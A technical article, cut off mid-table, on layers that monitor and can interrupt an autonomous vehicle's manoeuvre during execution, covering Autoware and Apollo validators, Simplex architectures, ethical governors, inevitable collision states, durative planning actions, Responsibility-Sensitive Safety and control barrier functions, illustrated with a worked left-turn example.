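# Interrupting an autonomous vehicle's manoeuvre during execution: ethical and safety layers

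## The driving system and the layers that can interrupt it

Software steers, brakes and accelerates an autonomous vehicle without a human handling each action. Much of the driving consists of manoeuvres, which are actions that take time, such as turning, overtaking or changing lanes. The software plans a manoeuvre before the car begins it, and many systems check the plan before acting on it. But a turn lasts several seconds. In that time an oncoming car can speed up or a cyclist can come out from behind a van, and a manoeuvre that looked safe at the start can become harmful part-way through. Engineers can therefore add a component that keeps testing the manoeuvre while the car carries it out, and that can stop or change it. The component may apply physical safety conditions, explicit ethical rules, or both.

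The idea of a layer that can interrupt the driving system has two sources. Control engineers back up complicated controllers with simple ones they can trust. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to write moral rules into software, have built components that block a robot's action before it happens. The automated vehicle under discussion is usually called the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the traffic around it.

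### From sensors to steering

The parts of a driving system are easiest to see in Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, because their code is public. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) describes the same sequence in both. Localisation estimates the vehicle's position from satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Perception turns radar, lidar and camera data into a list of objects with positions, sizes and orientations. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go next. The planner uses all of this to produce a trajectory, a path with a time attached to each point, and the controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

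These parts run at different speeds. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, a trajectory usually covers ten seconds, with a point every 0.1 seconds, but this spacing is not the rate at which the planner replaces the trajectory. The controller in Autoware 2.0.0 computes a new command every 0.03 seconds, or about 33 times a second. Perception is much slower. *ADPerf* (2025), a study of delays in driving software, found that Apollo's 3D obstacle detection processed 8.6 frames a second while its lidar delivered 20, and that it dropped more than half of the frames. Autoware took 128 milliseconds per frame. A car at 50 km/h covers about 1.8 metres in that time, before prediction and planning have begun.

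Other systems are faster. *Beyond Planning* (2026) describes one in which perception takes about 16 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle. The delay also varies within a single system. *COLA* (2023) found that in an earlier version of Apollo, prediction took up to 1.5 times as long in heavy traffic, and planning up to 1.8 times. It also found that the step that merges sensor data held back newly detected objects for their first few frames, so the planner could not yet react to them. New information is therefore likely to reach the planner latest at a busy junction.

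In the tests in *Beyond Planning*, driving performance collapsed when perception slowed to 5 Hz and the car held its last command between updates, but performance barely changed when a fast control path kept issuing new commands in the gaps. Those commands contain no new observation of the road. A car can therefore follow its trajectory smoothly on old information, and smooth steering is not evidence that it has detected a cyclist.

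Commercial systems increasingly merge the early steps into one learned model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single model that fuses the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. The model still produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts, which Waymo says it keeps partly for safety validation. A "pure end-to-end" network, which goes from raw sensor data to steering commands, need not expose these intermediate results. Without them, a layer added to the network would have to judge the commands alone or do its own sensing.

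### Where a layer can attach

An added layer can work inside the planner, screening candidate actions before the planner picks one, or it can sit between the planner and the controller, as Autoware's *Planning Validator* does. The validator is the last module a trajectory passes through before the controller. It checks the trajectory's age and shape, and whether the trajectory leads to a collision at an intersection or with a vehicle behind.

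Further along, Autoware's *Control Validator* compares the planned trajectory with the one the controller predicts the car will drive. The controller's commands then reach a gate, which Autoware's *Control component design* describes as a filter for abnormal commands that can also switch between command sources. The emergency brake also works at this end of the chain. According to Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, it predicts the car's path from the controller's output or the car's own motion sensors, then looks for obstacle points on that path. Autoware calls it "the last safety layer" because it has to work even when localisation or perception fails.

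A layer's position in the driving system limits what it can check. A layer near the wheels can test the car's actual motion, but it has little information about the reason for that motion or who is in the way. A layer inside the planner has full information about the scene but cannot confirm that the car is following the plan.

### One left turn, checked twice

On a road where traffic keeps to the right, for example, the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left across the oncoming lane, where a car is approaching. The planner proposes to turn ahead of that car.

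A planning-time check tests this proposal before the ego vehicle commits to it. The check compares the time the ego vehicle needs to clear the lane with the time the oncoming car needs to arrive. If the margin is too small, the ego vehicle stays where it is. Autoware runs such a check in its planner, where an intersection module keeps the ego vehicle waiting while an oncoming vehicle approaches, and again in the validator.

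If the check passes, the ego vehicle pulls out, and an execution-time check then repeats the test with new observations. The result may be different if the oncoming car has accelerated. Stopping or changing the turn after it has begun and before it is complete is an interruption. Whatever the ego vehicle does instead is the fallback, such as braking short of the oncoming lane or clearing it faster.

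The moment the car commits to the manoeuvre separates the two checks, and where the code sits matters little. A validator between the planner and the controller examines trajectories both before and during the turn. It works as an execution-time check only if it uses current observations and can do more than hold the car at the stop line, because it needs a sensible response for a car already in the junction.

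### What a layer may do

Layers differ greatly in what they may do when a test fails. The weakest power is to report the problem while the car drives on as planned. Autoware's validator, for example, by default passes an invalid trajectory to the controller unchanged and publishes a diagnostic message, which another part of the system may or may not act on.

A layer that can trigger replanning returns the problem to the planner. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for this. When a proposed action breaks a safety constraint, the layer converts the constraint into a form the planning software can use and requests a new action. It tests the new action and imposes its own only if that one also fails. The car still benefits from the planner's capabilities, but replanning takes extra computing time, which is trivial before a turn but may not be during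 one.

A veto blocks the planner's output. Under other settings, Autoware's validator can do this by replacing an invalid trajectory with the last valid one, either unchanged or with a soft stop. Halfway through the turn, however, the oncoming car may have just made the last valid trajectory dangerous. The soft stop, with a default deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, needs more than 12 metres to halt a car moving at 5 metres per second. Both settings are reasonable responses to a malformed trajectory, but that is a different fault from a sound plan that has become unsafe because conditions changed.

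The strongest power is to override the controls. When Autoware's emergency brake predicts a collision, the car makes an emergency stop regardless of the planned trajectory. Override is the only one of the four powers that does not depend on the planner to carry it out, and it does the most damage if the layer is wrong.

### Safety layers and ethical layers

A safety layer acts when a physical condition, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead, is at risk. An ethical layer evaluates the planner's output using explicit rules, utilities or scores about harm, duty or the interests of the people affected. In the left turn, a safety layer checks whether the two cars will reach the same point at the same time. An ethical layer matters when every option puts somebody at risk, as when stopping would expose the passengers to the oncoming car but hurrying on would endanger a pedestrian at the far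 kerb.

The ethical and safety layers often agree, since not hitting people is both a moral rule and a safety condition. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) discusses a small robot for which they can disagree. A person is walking towards a hole. The robot simulates each possible action and scores the result for itself and the person: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least bad for the person, even if that means colliding with them to stop them from falling. A safety layer that banned all collisions would prevent the robot from doing this.

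The scores in that example are ethical judgements. A safety layer also contains some, though they are less visible. Someone decided how large a gap must be, and that decision divides risk between the passengers and everyone else on the road.

The two kinds of layer also need different information. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier design, Perception Simplex, with an obstacle detector whose performance can be proven within stated limits. The detector establishes that an obstacle exists but does not identify it, which is enough to justify braking but not to apply a rule that gives special protection to vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and others with no vehicle body around them). Vision-language models, which interpret images using general knowledge, offer a richer understanding of the scene, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026)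 reports that they are too slow for real-time control. An ethical layer that relied on one would have to run it in parallel with the control loop.

### Two lineages

Safety layers of this kind derive from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. It combines two controllers so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). The more capable controller is too complex to verify, so a simple, verified controller backs it up. The simple controller takes over when the complex one would lead the system out of the region where the simple one can still recover it. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) states that the system should reject any command that might lead to instability and give every other command the benefit of the doubt. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated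 flight software should keep the aircraft within limits that a second controller, based on the older control laws of the 747, can handle.

Sha also explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and if a simple checker detects an error or a timer runs out, a slow but verified program does the job instead. The failed attempt loses only time, because the original list is still there. A car halfway across a lane, by contrast, cannot return to its starting position in the same way. The safety proof that Bansal and colleagues give for their version requires the system to start in a state from which a verified safe action exists, and each such action must lead to another state of that kind. The guarantee no longer applies once the car has no safe action left.

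Ethical layers have a precursor in military robotics. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a component that tested a robot's proposed use of lethal force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It was placed between the robot's controller and its actuators, the parts that carry out commands. An attack could go ahead only if it broke no prohibition, some rule required it, and the expected harm to bystanders was acceptable. Otherwise the governor suppressed it and reported the failed rule so that the robot or its commander could replan. In one simulated test, the governor blocked a drone's attack on enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery because of the rule protecting cultural property.

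The governor tested each action before it was carried out, and its default was not to fire. A moving car has no equivalent of holding fire, because even braking can injure someone if the car is in the oncoming lane. Later ethical layers for vehicles, covered in a later section, still mostly screened actions in advance.

### Why add a layer, and what it costs

The usual argument for adding a separate safety layer, rather than improving the planner, is that engineers can verify a small component with a narrow task but not a large learned planner, however well it performs on average. Autoware includes an independent validator for a more everyday reason. Users add and replace planning modules, which makes it hard to hold every function to the same standard, so the validator maintains a minimum level of safety whatever they install.

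Waymo's cars also run a separate validation layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The company calls this layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale, but the industry has not settled the matter. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end systems, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Waymo's layer is also "AI-based", so it lacks the simplicity on which Sha's argument depends. It may still catch errors that the planner misses, but its independence has to be tested and can't be inferred from the architecture. Neither of Waymo's posts reports how often the layer intervenes or how often it does so wrongly.

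One drawback of Perception Simplex is its caution. It can respond only with a full stop, and Bansal and colleagues report that it can degrade driving substantially even when the learned software has made no mistake. They say the limited performance of safety monitors is a major bottleneck for the whole approach.

A layer also uses computing time and misses problems its designers did not account for. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) fed a simulated car faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted zone. Over 108 runs, the car completed its mission 44% of the time both with no layer and with a Simplex-type layer, which took about 12 milliseconds per step. Their own monitor, which also predicted whether the mission could still succeed, raised the figure to 73% and took less than 0.1 milliseconds.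 They chose faults that a collision check would not detect, so the result does not measure how well a Simplex layer prevents crashes. Another collision-avoidance layer in the same test switched to its fallback almost 50 times per run, and the car completed its mission no more often than with no layer.

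## Why a manoeuvre approved in advance may still have to be stopped

A planning-time check relies on predictions. In the left turn, both of the times it compares are predicted, so the turn can still go wrong even if the check is correct given everything the sensors have detected. Once the car has pulled out, its momentum may also make it hard to abandon a plan that was easy to reject at the stop line a second earlier.

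### What can change after approval

The sensors may pick up somebody who was hidden, or another driver may do something the vehicle did not predict. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, call such events contingencies. Designers know their form in advance, such as a car emerging from behind an obstruction or merging aggressively, but not when they will happen or how likely they are. According to this review, the basic difficulty is that what happens on the road doesn't match what the controller assumed. A driver who was yielding can abruptly cut in, and the ego vehicle's measurements may give no reliable warning of it.

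A safety check can work as designed and still miss a crash when another vehicle doesn't move as the check assumes. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, simulated traffic on a three-lane highway and compared when three safety metrics raised alarms with when a crash actually became unavoidable. In one run, another car was cutting in front of the ego vehicle. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric gave no alarm because it assumes that other cars keep their present speed and heading, in which case the ego vehicle could still have escaped into the next lane. But the other car was cutting in more sharply than that, which left no escape. Time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles meet if neither changes speed or direction, gave no alarm either, because the other car was not yet in the ego vehicle's lane.

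Even a metric that assumes the worst of other drivers can fail to warn of a crash. In another run, both cars moved into the same lane and crashed, and none of the three metrics raised an alarm in time. One of them, the Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric, assumes that the other driver will do the worst thing possible. It failed because it represented each car as a single circle, and the circles had not touched when the cars collided.

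The ego vehicle can also deviate from its planned trajectory, which is called tracking error. If the planner assumed 8 metres per second and the car enters the turn at 9, the check approved a different turn from the one the car is making, even if everyone else behaves as predicted.

Momentum makes each of these changes harder to correct. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, explains why with a robot that can move only along a line. To brake from speed v to a stop at deceleration a, the robot needs a distance of v²/2a, so it must never come closer than that to a stationary object. If the object is approaching at speed w, the robot must stop and then reverse until it matches the object's speed, which increases the distance to (v + w)²/2a. At 8 metres per second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the robot needs 5.3 m for a stationary object but 12 m for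 one approaching at 4 metres per second. A check that looked only for empty space would approve every position inside that distance, because they are all empty.

### The left turn in numbers

Suppose the ego vehicle is moving at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) towards the oncoming lane. It starts braking 0.3 seconds after a hazard appears and slows at 6 metres per second squared. It travels 2.4 m before braking and 5.3 m while braking, so it needs 7.7 m to stop. The oncoming lane is 4 m wide and the car is 4.5 m long. For simplicity, the car crosses the lane in a straight line, and all distances run from its front bumper to the near edge of the lane.

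If the hazard appears when the car is 10 m from the lane, the car brakes and stops 2.3 m short of the lane, losing a few seconds.

If the hazard appears when the car is 5 m from the lane, the same braking stops the car 2.7 m inside the lane, blocking more than half of it. If the car continues instead, it must travel 13.5 m to clear the lane (5 m to reach it, 4 m to cross it and 4.5 m for the car's own length), which takes 1.7 seconds. An oncoming car 40 m away at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) arrives after 2.7 seconds. Continuing therefore clears the lane with a second to spare, whereas braking stops the car in the oncoming car's path.

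If the oncoming car is instead 20 m away, it arrives after 1.3 seconds. Neither continuing nor braking avoids the conflict, because the ego vehicle's rear 2.8 m would still be in the lane if it continued, and its front 2.5 m would be there if it braked. Accelerating would help only if the ego vehicle could gain speed at 5.3 metres per second squared as soon as it had reacted. Few cars can do that, and it would use tyre grip that the vehicle also needs for turning.

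*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the danger of a missed detection by the constant deceleration the car would then need to avoid a collision, given its reaction time. Stopping short of the lane from 10 m away requires moderate braking, at 4.2 metres per second squared. From 5 m away it requires 12.3, which is more than an ordinary car's tyres can provide. The car covers those 5 m in about 0.6 seconds at this speed, so a detection delayed by that long would leave it unable to stop in time.

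The 2.3 m margin in the 10 m case is also fragile:

| Conditions | Distance needed to stop | Where the car stops if the hazard appears at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7.7 m | 2.3 m short of the lane |
| Reaction time of 0.8 s | 11.7 m | 1.7 m inside the lane |
| Speed of 9 m/s | about 9.5 m | about 0.5 m short of the lane |
| Braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road | 10.4 m | 0.4 m inside the lane |

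With an extra half-second of reaction time, the vehicle travels another 4 m and fails to stop in time in a case that looked comfortable. Much smaller delays matter too, since at this speed the vehicle travels a metre in the 128 milliseconds that Autoware's perception took per frame in the delay tests described earlier.

There can be a dead zone, a stretch of road where the ego vehicle can neither stop before the oncoming car's lane nor clear it in time. When the oncoming car is 20 m away, the ego vehicle can clear the lane in time only if it is within 2.2 m of the lane, and it can stop short only if it is at least 7.7 m from the lane. The dead zone disappears if the oncoming car is at least 30.4 m away when the ego vehicle passes the 7.7 m mark, because the ego vehicle needs 2.0 seconds to clear the lane and has at least that long.

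A planning-time check could require that distance before letting the turn begin. But even if the check measures the gap correctly, the oncoming driver could then accelerate. At 3 metres per second squared, the oncoming car would arrive after 1.7 seconds, while part of the ego vehicle is still in the lane.

### Braking is not a neutral choice

Once the ego vehicle is moving, it can no longer simply wait. The layer must either let it continue across the lane or brake, which would stop it somewhere the planner did not choose. As the two cases at 5 m show, the safer choice depends heavily on the rest of the scene. With the other car 40 m away, braking creates a conflict that continuing would have avoided.

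Under some definitions of safety, braking would still be the better choice. *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept*, by Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, considers a robot with a limited field of view among moving objects it knows nothing about. Since nobody can guarantee that such a robot will never be in a collision, the paper adopts the weaker guarantee of "passive motion safety", which means that if a collision is inevitable, the robot will be at rest when it happens. That is a reasonable standard for a slow robot among pedestrians, who can walk around it. In the left turn it is perverse, because the braking ego vehicle meets it while blocking the lane, having come to rest after 1.6 seconds, a full second before the oncoming car arrives.

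Braking also affects the traffic behind. In *Determining the Maximum Time Horizon for Vehicles to Safely Follow a Trajectory*, Magdici, Ye and Althoff leave following vehicles out of their safety calculation on the grounds that each vehicle should avoid those ahead of it. This is a defensible rule about responsibility, but it does not prevent a rear-end crash when the car in front stops suddenly in a junction.

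A clean driving record does not prove that stopping is harmless. Fraichard examined several museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had operated in crowds without notable collisions. Their collision-avoidance methods all had gaps, and several treated moving people as stationary objects. He conjectured that the robots had avoided collisions only because people got out of their way. An autonomous vehicle that often stops part-way into junctions could also have a clean record as long as other drivers have room to brake.

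### The last point to interrupt

The last point to interrupt a manoeuvre is the latest moment at which a given fallback still avoids the harm. It depends on both the fallback and the manoeuvre, so one turn can have several such points. In the left turn, the last point for braking is 7.7 m before the lane. A car 10 m from the lane reaches that point in 0.28 seconds.

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger in traffic, gives a formal version called time to manoeuvre. Take every moment between now and the predicted collision, and keep those at which starting the chosen manoeuvre would hold the distance between the two road users above zero from then on. The time to manoeuvre is the latest of these moments, or minus infinity if there are none. With braking as the manoeuvre it becomes time to brake, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment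 and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as the time until braking must start. There are similar measures for steering away and for accelerating hard. The time to react is the largest value over a set M of available manoeuvres:

TTR = max over m in M of TTM(m)

Time to manoeuvre runs until the moment the manoeuvre must start, so a layer that uses this measure must decide earlier by the full reaction time. In the left turn, a car at the 10 m mark must start braking within 0.58 seconds, which leaves 0.28 seconds to decide if the reaction time is 0.3 seconds. If the reaction time is 0.8 seconds, the deadline for deciding passed 0.22 seconds before the car reached that mark. The time to react also depends on what the set M contains. If a designer includes hard acceleration and the car cannot deliver it, the computed deadline will be too late.

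The larger problem is that the last moment at which a collision can be avoided depends on what other road users are about to do. Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing recorded trajectories afterwards. For each moment of a trip, a solver searches for any sequence of steering, braking and acceleration, within the grip of the tyres, that would have kept the ego vehicle clear of every other car. The other cars' paths come from the record, so they don't have to be predicted, but the method assumes that those cars would not have reacted to a different move by the ego vehicle. If the solver finds no such sequence, the collision was unavoidable from that moment. This is useful for judging a layer after the event, but the layer can't use the method while the car is driving because the other cars' future paths aren't yet known.

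Magdici and colleagues compute a cautious substitute during the drive. They replace the unknown path of each vehicle ahead with the whole area it could occupy while obeying traffic rules. They then calculate how long the ego vehicle can follow its trajectory and still have an emergency manoeuvre available. To do this, they find when the planned trajectory first enters one of these areas, then work backwards to the latest moment at which full braking would still stop the vehicle in time. Another manoeuvre, such as steering while braking, may allow a later start, so they use a binary search to look for one between these two times. Preparing such manoeuvres in advance produces fail-safe trajectories, which are part of the choice of fallback.

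The method was tested on traffic recorded on a Los Angeles freeway. In one scenario, the ego vehicle drove at 16 metres per second and began 18 metres from a vehicle travelling at about 12 metres per second. It could safely follow its trajectory for 2 seconds and, after new measurements, for another 1.4 seconds. The safe time shortened as the ego vehicle approached the traffic ahead. Because the method allows for everything other vehicles might lawfully do, its deadline will usually come before the last moment when the car could safely abandon the manoeuvre. A car that always stopped at that deadline would therefore abandon many manoeuvres that would have ended well.

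Waiting gives the safety layer better evidence but leaves it less room to act. When Yan and colleagues required alarms 0.5 or 1.0 seconds before a collision became unavoidable, all three metrics generally detected a smaller share of the dangerous cases. Zheng and colleagues describe this trade-off as a choice between two designs. A reactive planner follows its normal plan until it has observed or reliably inferred what the other driver is doing, then switches to a fallback. This can succeed only if the inference comes before the last point at which the manoeuvre can be interrupted. A proactive planner starts on a trajectory that lets it either proceed or stop, and commits to one of them at a later branching time.

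Approaching the left turn more slowly is a simple way to keep both options open. At 5 metres per second the ego vehicle needs 3.6 m to stop, so from the 10 m mark the layer has about 1.3 seconds to observe and decide, a second more than before. However, the vehicle is exposed for longer if it goes ahead. It takes 2.4 seconds to clear the lane from its last stopping point, and the oncoming car must be at least 36 m away at that moment rather than 30 m.

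### Inevitable collision states

Once it is too late to start any available fallback, the car is in what Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, call an inevitable collision state, from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the car follows. The definition accounts for the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles. The car need not be touching anything, and may look safe in a photograph. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away. At very low speeds, these states are almost all collisions already, but the set grows dramatically as speed rises.

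The concept also explains how a check that looks several seconds ahead can approve a motion that will end in a collision. Fraichard describes a robot that is bound to meet an approaching object but can delay the collision by braking. If the check doesn't look as far ahead as the latest time the collision could happen, it finds no collision on the braking trajectory and accepts it. Looking further ahead doesn't always solve this, because the collision may lie beyond any fixed limit. A robot among stationary objects only needs to look ahead for as long as it takes to stop. With moving objects, Fraichard argues, the robot should reason without a time limit, or at least until it reaches a goal known to be safe. A car's planner can't do this literally, which is one reason to keep testing during the manoeuvre.

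Whether a collision counts as inevitable depends on the calculation's assumptions. When the ego vehicle is 5 m from the lane and the other car is 20 m away, the ego vehicle cannot avoid a collision if it can only brake or hold its speed. It might avoid one by steering more tightly, or the other driver might prevent it by braking sharply. A designer who assumes the other driver will brake will classify fewer states as inevitable collisions, and will wrongly exclude some.

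No amount of checking can guarantee that a car will never be in a state where a collision is unavoidable. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives the example of another road user swerving abruptly into the ego vehicle's path, leaving it no trajectory that avoids a collision. According to the study, a long enough look-ahead can meaningfully reduce the probability of a collision. In its tests with small-scale racing cars, a longer look-ahead also made the backup controller take over significantly more often.

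### Actions with duration in formal planning

Researchers in automated planning met a similar problem when they tried to describe actions that take time. A classical planner treats actions as instantaneous, with preconditions that must be true beforehand and effects that are true afterwards. Martín, Morelli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Optimized Execution of PDDL Plans using Behavior Trees* that this style of planning assumes a closed world, in which nothing changes except through the planned actions. That assumption is false for a robot in a real building, so they conclude that the robot must keep checking an action's requirements while the action runs.

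If a planner treats the left turn as an instantaneous action, the turn has a precondition, "the gap is large enough", and an effect, "the car is in the side road", but no moment when the car is halfway across. The planner therefore cannot represent an observation made during the turn, a decision to stop, or where the car would be if it stopped.

*PDDL2.1* (2011), which Maria Fox and Derek Long first published in 2003, extended the standard planning language, PDDL, with durative actions. Whoever defines such an action must label each condition "at start", "at end" or "over all", which covers the time between the start and the end but excludes those two points. In the paper's example, a crane loads a truck. The truck must be at the loading place at the start and over all, because it cannot drive away while the crane is working, but it may leave at the instant loading finishes. The crane must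 hold the cargo at the end but not over all, so in principle it could put the cargo down and pick it up again. A condition that must hold from the first instant to the last needs all three labels.

A model can miss a hazard if it checks a condition only at the start of an action. In an example that Martín and colleagues use to introduce the language, a robot takes five units of time to move between rooms, and the rooms must be connected only at the start. If somebody locked the door after two units, the action as written would still be valid. The rover in *PDDL2.1* is better specified because its route must be traversable "over all", meaning throughout the action. A left turn that requires a gap in traffic only at the start has the same defect as the robot's move, because the model would still treat the turn as valid if an oncoming driver accelerated and closed the gap.

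The robot example also shows a problem with stopping an action half-way. The model removes the robot from the old room when the move starts and places it in the new room only when the move ends, so in between the robot has no location. This does no harm if every move finishes, but an interrupted car needs a new plan that starts from such an intermediate position. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) have their agent replan from the state in which the old plan broke off. They also require every precondition to hold until the action ends. In their disaster-relief example, building a shelter takes four units of time and requires that no earthquake shock has been detected, so a shock in the third unit breaks the condition just as one beforehand would. This is safer than checking preconditions only before the action starts, but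 it does not suit a turn, because the precondition "the car is behind the stop line" must become false soon after the turn begins.

In *The Case for Durative Actions*, David Smith of NASA (2011) objected that the durative actions in *PDDL2.1* were still too crude. He described a spacecraft that turns by firing its thrusters, coasting for several minutes and firing them again to stop the rotation. Because *PDDL2.1* allows conditions and effects only at the ends of an action or throughout it, the model has to reserve the controller for the whole turn, although the spacecraft needs it only during the two firings. Smith proposed conditions that apply over chosen parts of an action. The same idea would help in modelling a car's turn. In the 5 m case, a conflict can occur only while the car occupies the oncoming lane, from 0.6 to 1.7 seconds.

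In *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011), Fox and Long go further and divide an activity into a start, a process and a stop. The process runs until the agent or an event in the world ends it. Smith thought this division unnecessary for many practical problems, particularly where nobody can deliberately interrupt the process. A car's turn can be deliberately interrupted, so by that reasoning it does need the division. In this model, braking is also a process in its own right, with a duration and an end position.

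Some robot software now acts on such conditions. *ROSA* (2025), a system that helps robots adapt to changes, gives each action an "over all" condition requiring it to remain feasible while it runs, and triggers replanning if that condition fails. AutoAgent0, covered in a later section on simulation, also has separate checks before and during execution.

The designer still has to choose the right condition. "The oncoming lane is empty" would be too strict for the left turn, because it rules out a crossing that finishes a second before the other car arrives. A better condition is that the turning car can still either stop short of the lane or clear it in time. But if the layer waits for that condition to fail, the car is already in the dead zone, where it can do neither. The layer has to test one step ahead and interrupt the turn if the car would be in the dead zone by the next test. With a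 test every 0.1 seconds, a car at 8 metres per second moves 0.8 m between tests.

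## Setting the safety conditions that trigger an interruption

The layer tests a manoeuvre against a safety condition several times a second. In the left turn, the condition was that the car could still either stop short of the oncoming lane or clear it in time, but this fits only one kind of manoeuvre. Engineers have written more general conditions in three forms: a minimum distance to other vehicles, a set of states that the car must not leave, and a formal version of a written rule such as a traffic law. Whichever form they use, they have to decide how badly other road users might behave, which largely determines how early the layer interrupts.

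### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of distance rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, rather than one that is never in an accident, because a car boxed in on a busy highway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS puts numbers on the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It starts from five plain rules: don't run into the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, wait for others to give right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

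The rule about the car in front becomes a formula. Suppose the front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes a response time ρ to react and may still be accelerating at a_max during it. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

or zero if the result is negative. Take both cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_max = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and 55.1 m while braking, and the front car covers 25 m while stopping. The safe gap is therefore 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving. With a response time of 1 second it grows to 56.5 m, because the rear car travels further before braking and is also going faster when it starts.

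A situation is "dangerous" when the gap is below d_min. The rear car must then make the RSS "proper response". Its acceleration may not exceed a_max during the response time, and after that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. According to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. The danger threshold is thus the last point at which to interrupt a manoeuvre, assuming that the fallback is braking at b_min and that the front car brakes as hard as the model allows for.

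The proof that this works is an induction over time. The rear car starts from a safe situation, and whenever the situation becomes dangerous, the formula leaves enough room for the proper response to end in a safe gap or a full stop before the cars touch. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. Raising b_max from 8 to 10 in the example increases the gap to 45.4 m, and an infinite b_max, which treats every car ahead as already stationary, increases it to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say such a gap would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values.

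For a lane change, RSS adds a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if both the forward and sideways distances are unsafe, and the proper response depends on which became unsafe last. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 m wide, are side by side in lanes 3.5 m wide, with 1.7 m between them. The ego vehicle begins to move across at 1 m/s. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration of up to 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and a final margin of 0.1 m, the safe sideways distance is 1.4 m. The ego vehicle reaches this distance after moving 0.3 m. Because the sideways distance became unsafe last, the vehicle must stop moving sideways but need not brake in the forward direction. In the worst case, it stops about 0.7 m over the lane line and may then move back.

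Overtaking in the oncoming lane requires a different safe distance because the cars are approaching each other. RSS assumes that both brake to a stop and that the one on the wrong side brakes harder. If both travel at 20 m/s, and the overtaking car brakes at 4 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s², the safe distance is 149 m. If the oncoming driver never brakes, no distance is enough, because a car stopped in the oncoming lane is still in the way. For such cases, RSS also requires evasive action if it would not cause another accident.

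At junctions, a car without priority may enter if the car with priority can stop in time. With the values from the first example, an oncoming car travelling at 15 m/s needs 39.8 m to stop. In the left turn, the rule would therefore barely allow the ego vehicle to enter ahead of a car 40 m away, and would not allow it to enter ahead of one 20 m away.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run outside the vehicle, where any network delay would lengthen the response time. A practical drawback of RSS is that it places almost no limit on the car until it reaches the threshold, then requires firm braking. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, notes that proper responses can considerably reduce comfort and increase fuel use.

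### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function can make the intervention gradual. The designer chooses a function h of the car's state that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe set. The layer then accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero, so a car that starts inside the safe set stays inside it.

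In the left turn, suppose that the ego vehicle must stop before the oncoming lane. Let h be its distance d from the lane minus its braking distance, so h = d − v²/2b. Leaving out reaction time, the condition then limits the acceleration u to

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With v = 8 metres per second and b = 6 metres per second squared, the limits are:

| Distance from the lane | h | Highest acceleration allowed, γ = 1 | Highest acceleration allowed, γ = 2 |
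|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m | 8.7 m | +0.5 m/s² | +7.0 m/s² |
| 10 m | 4.7 m | −2.5 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
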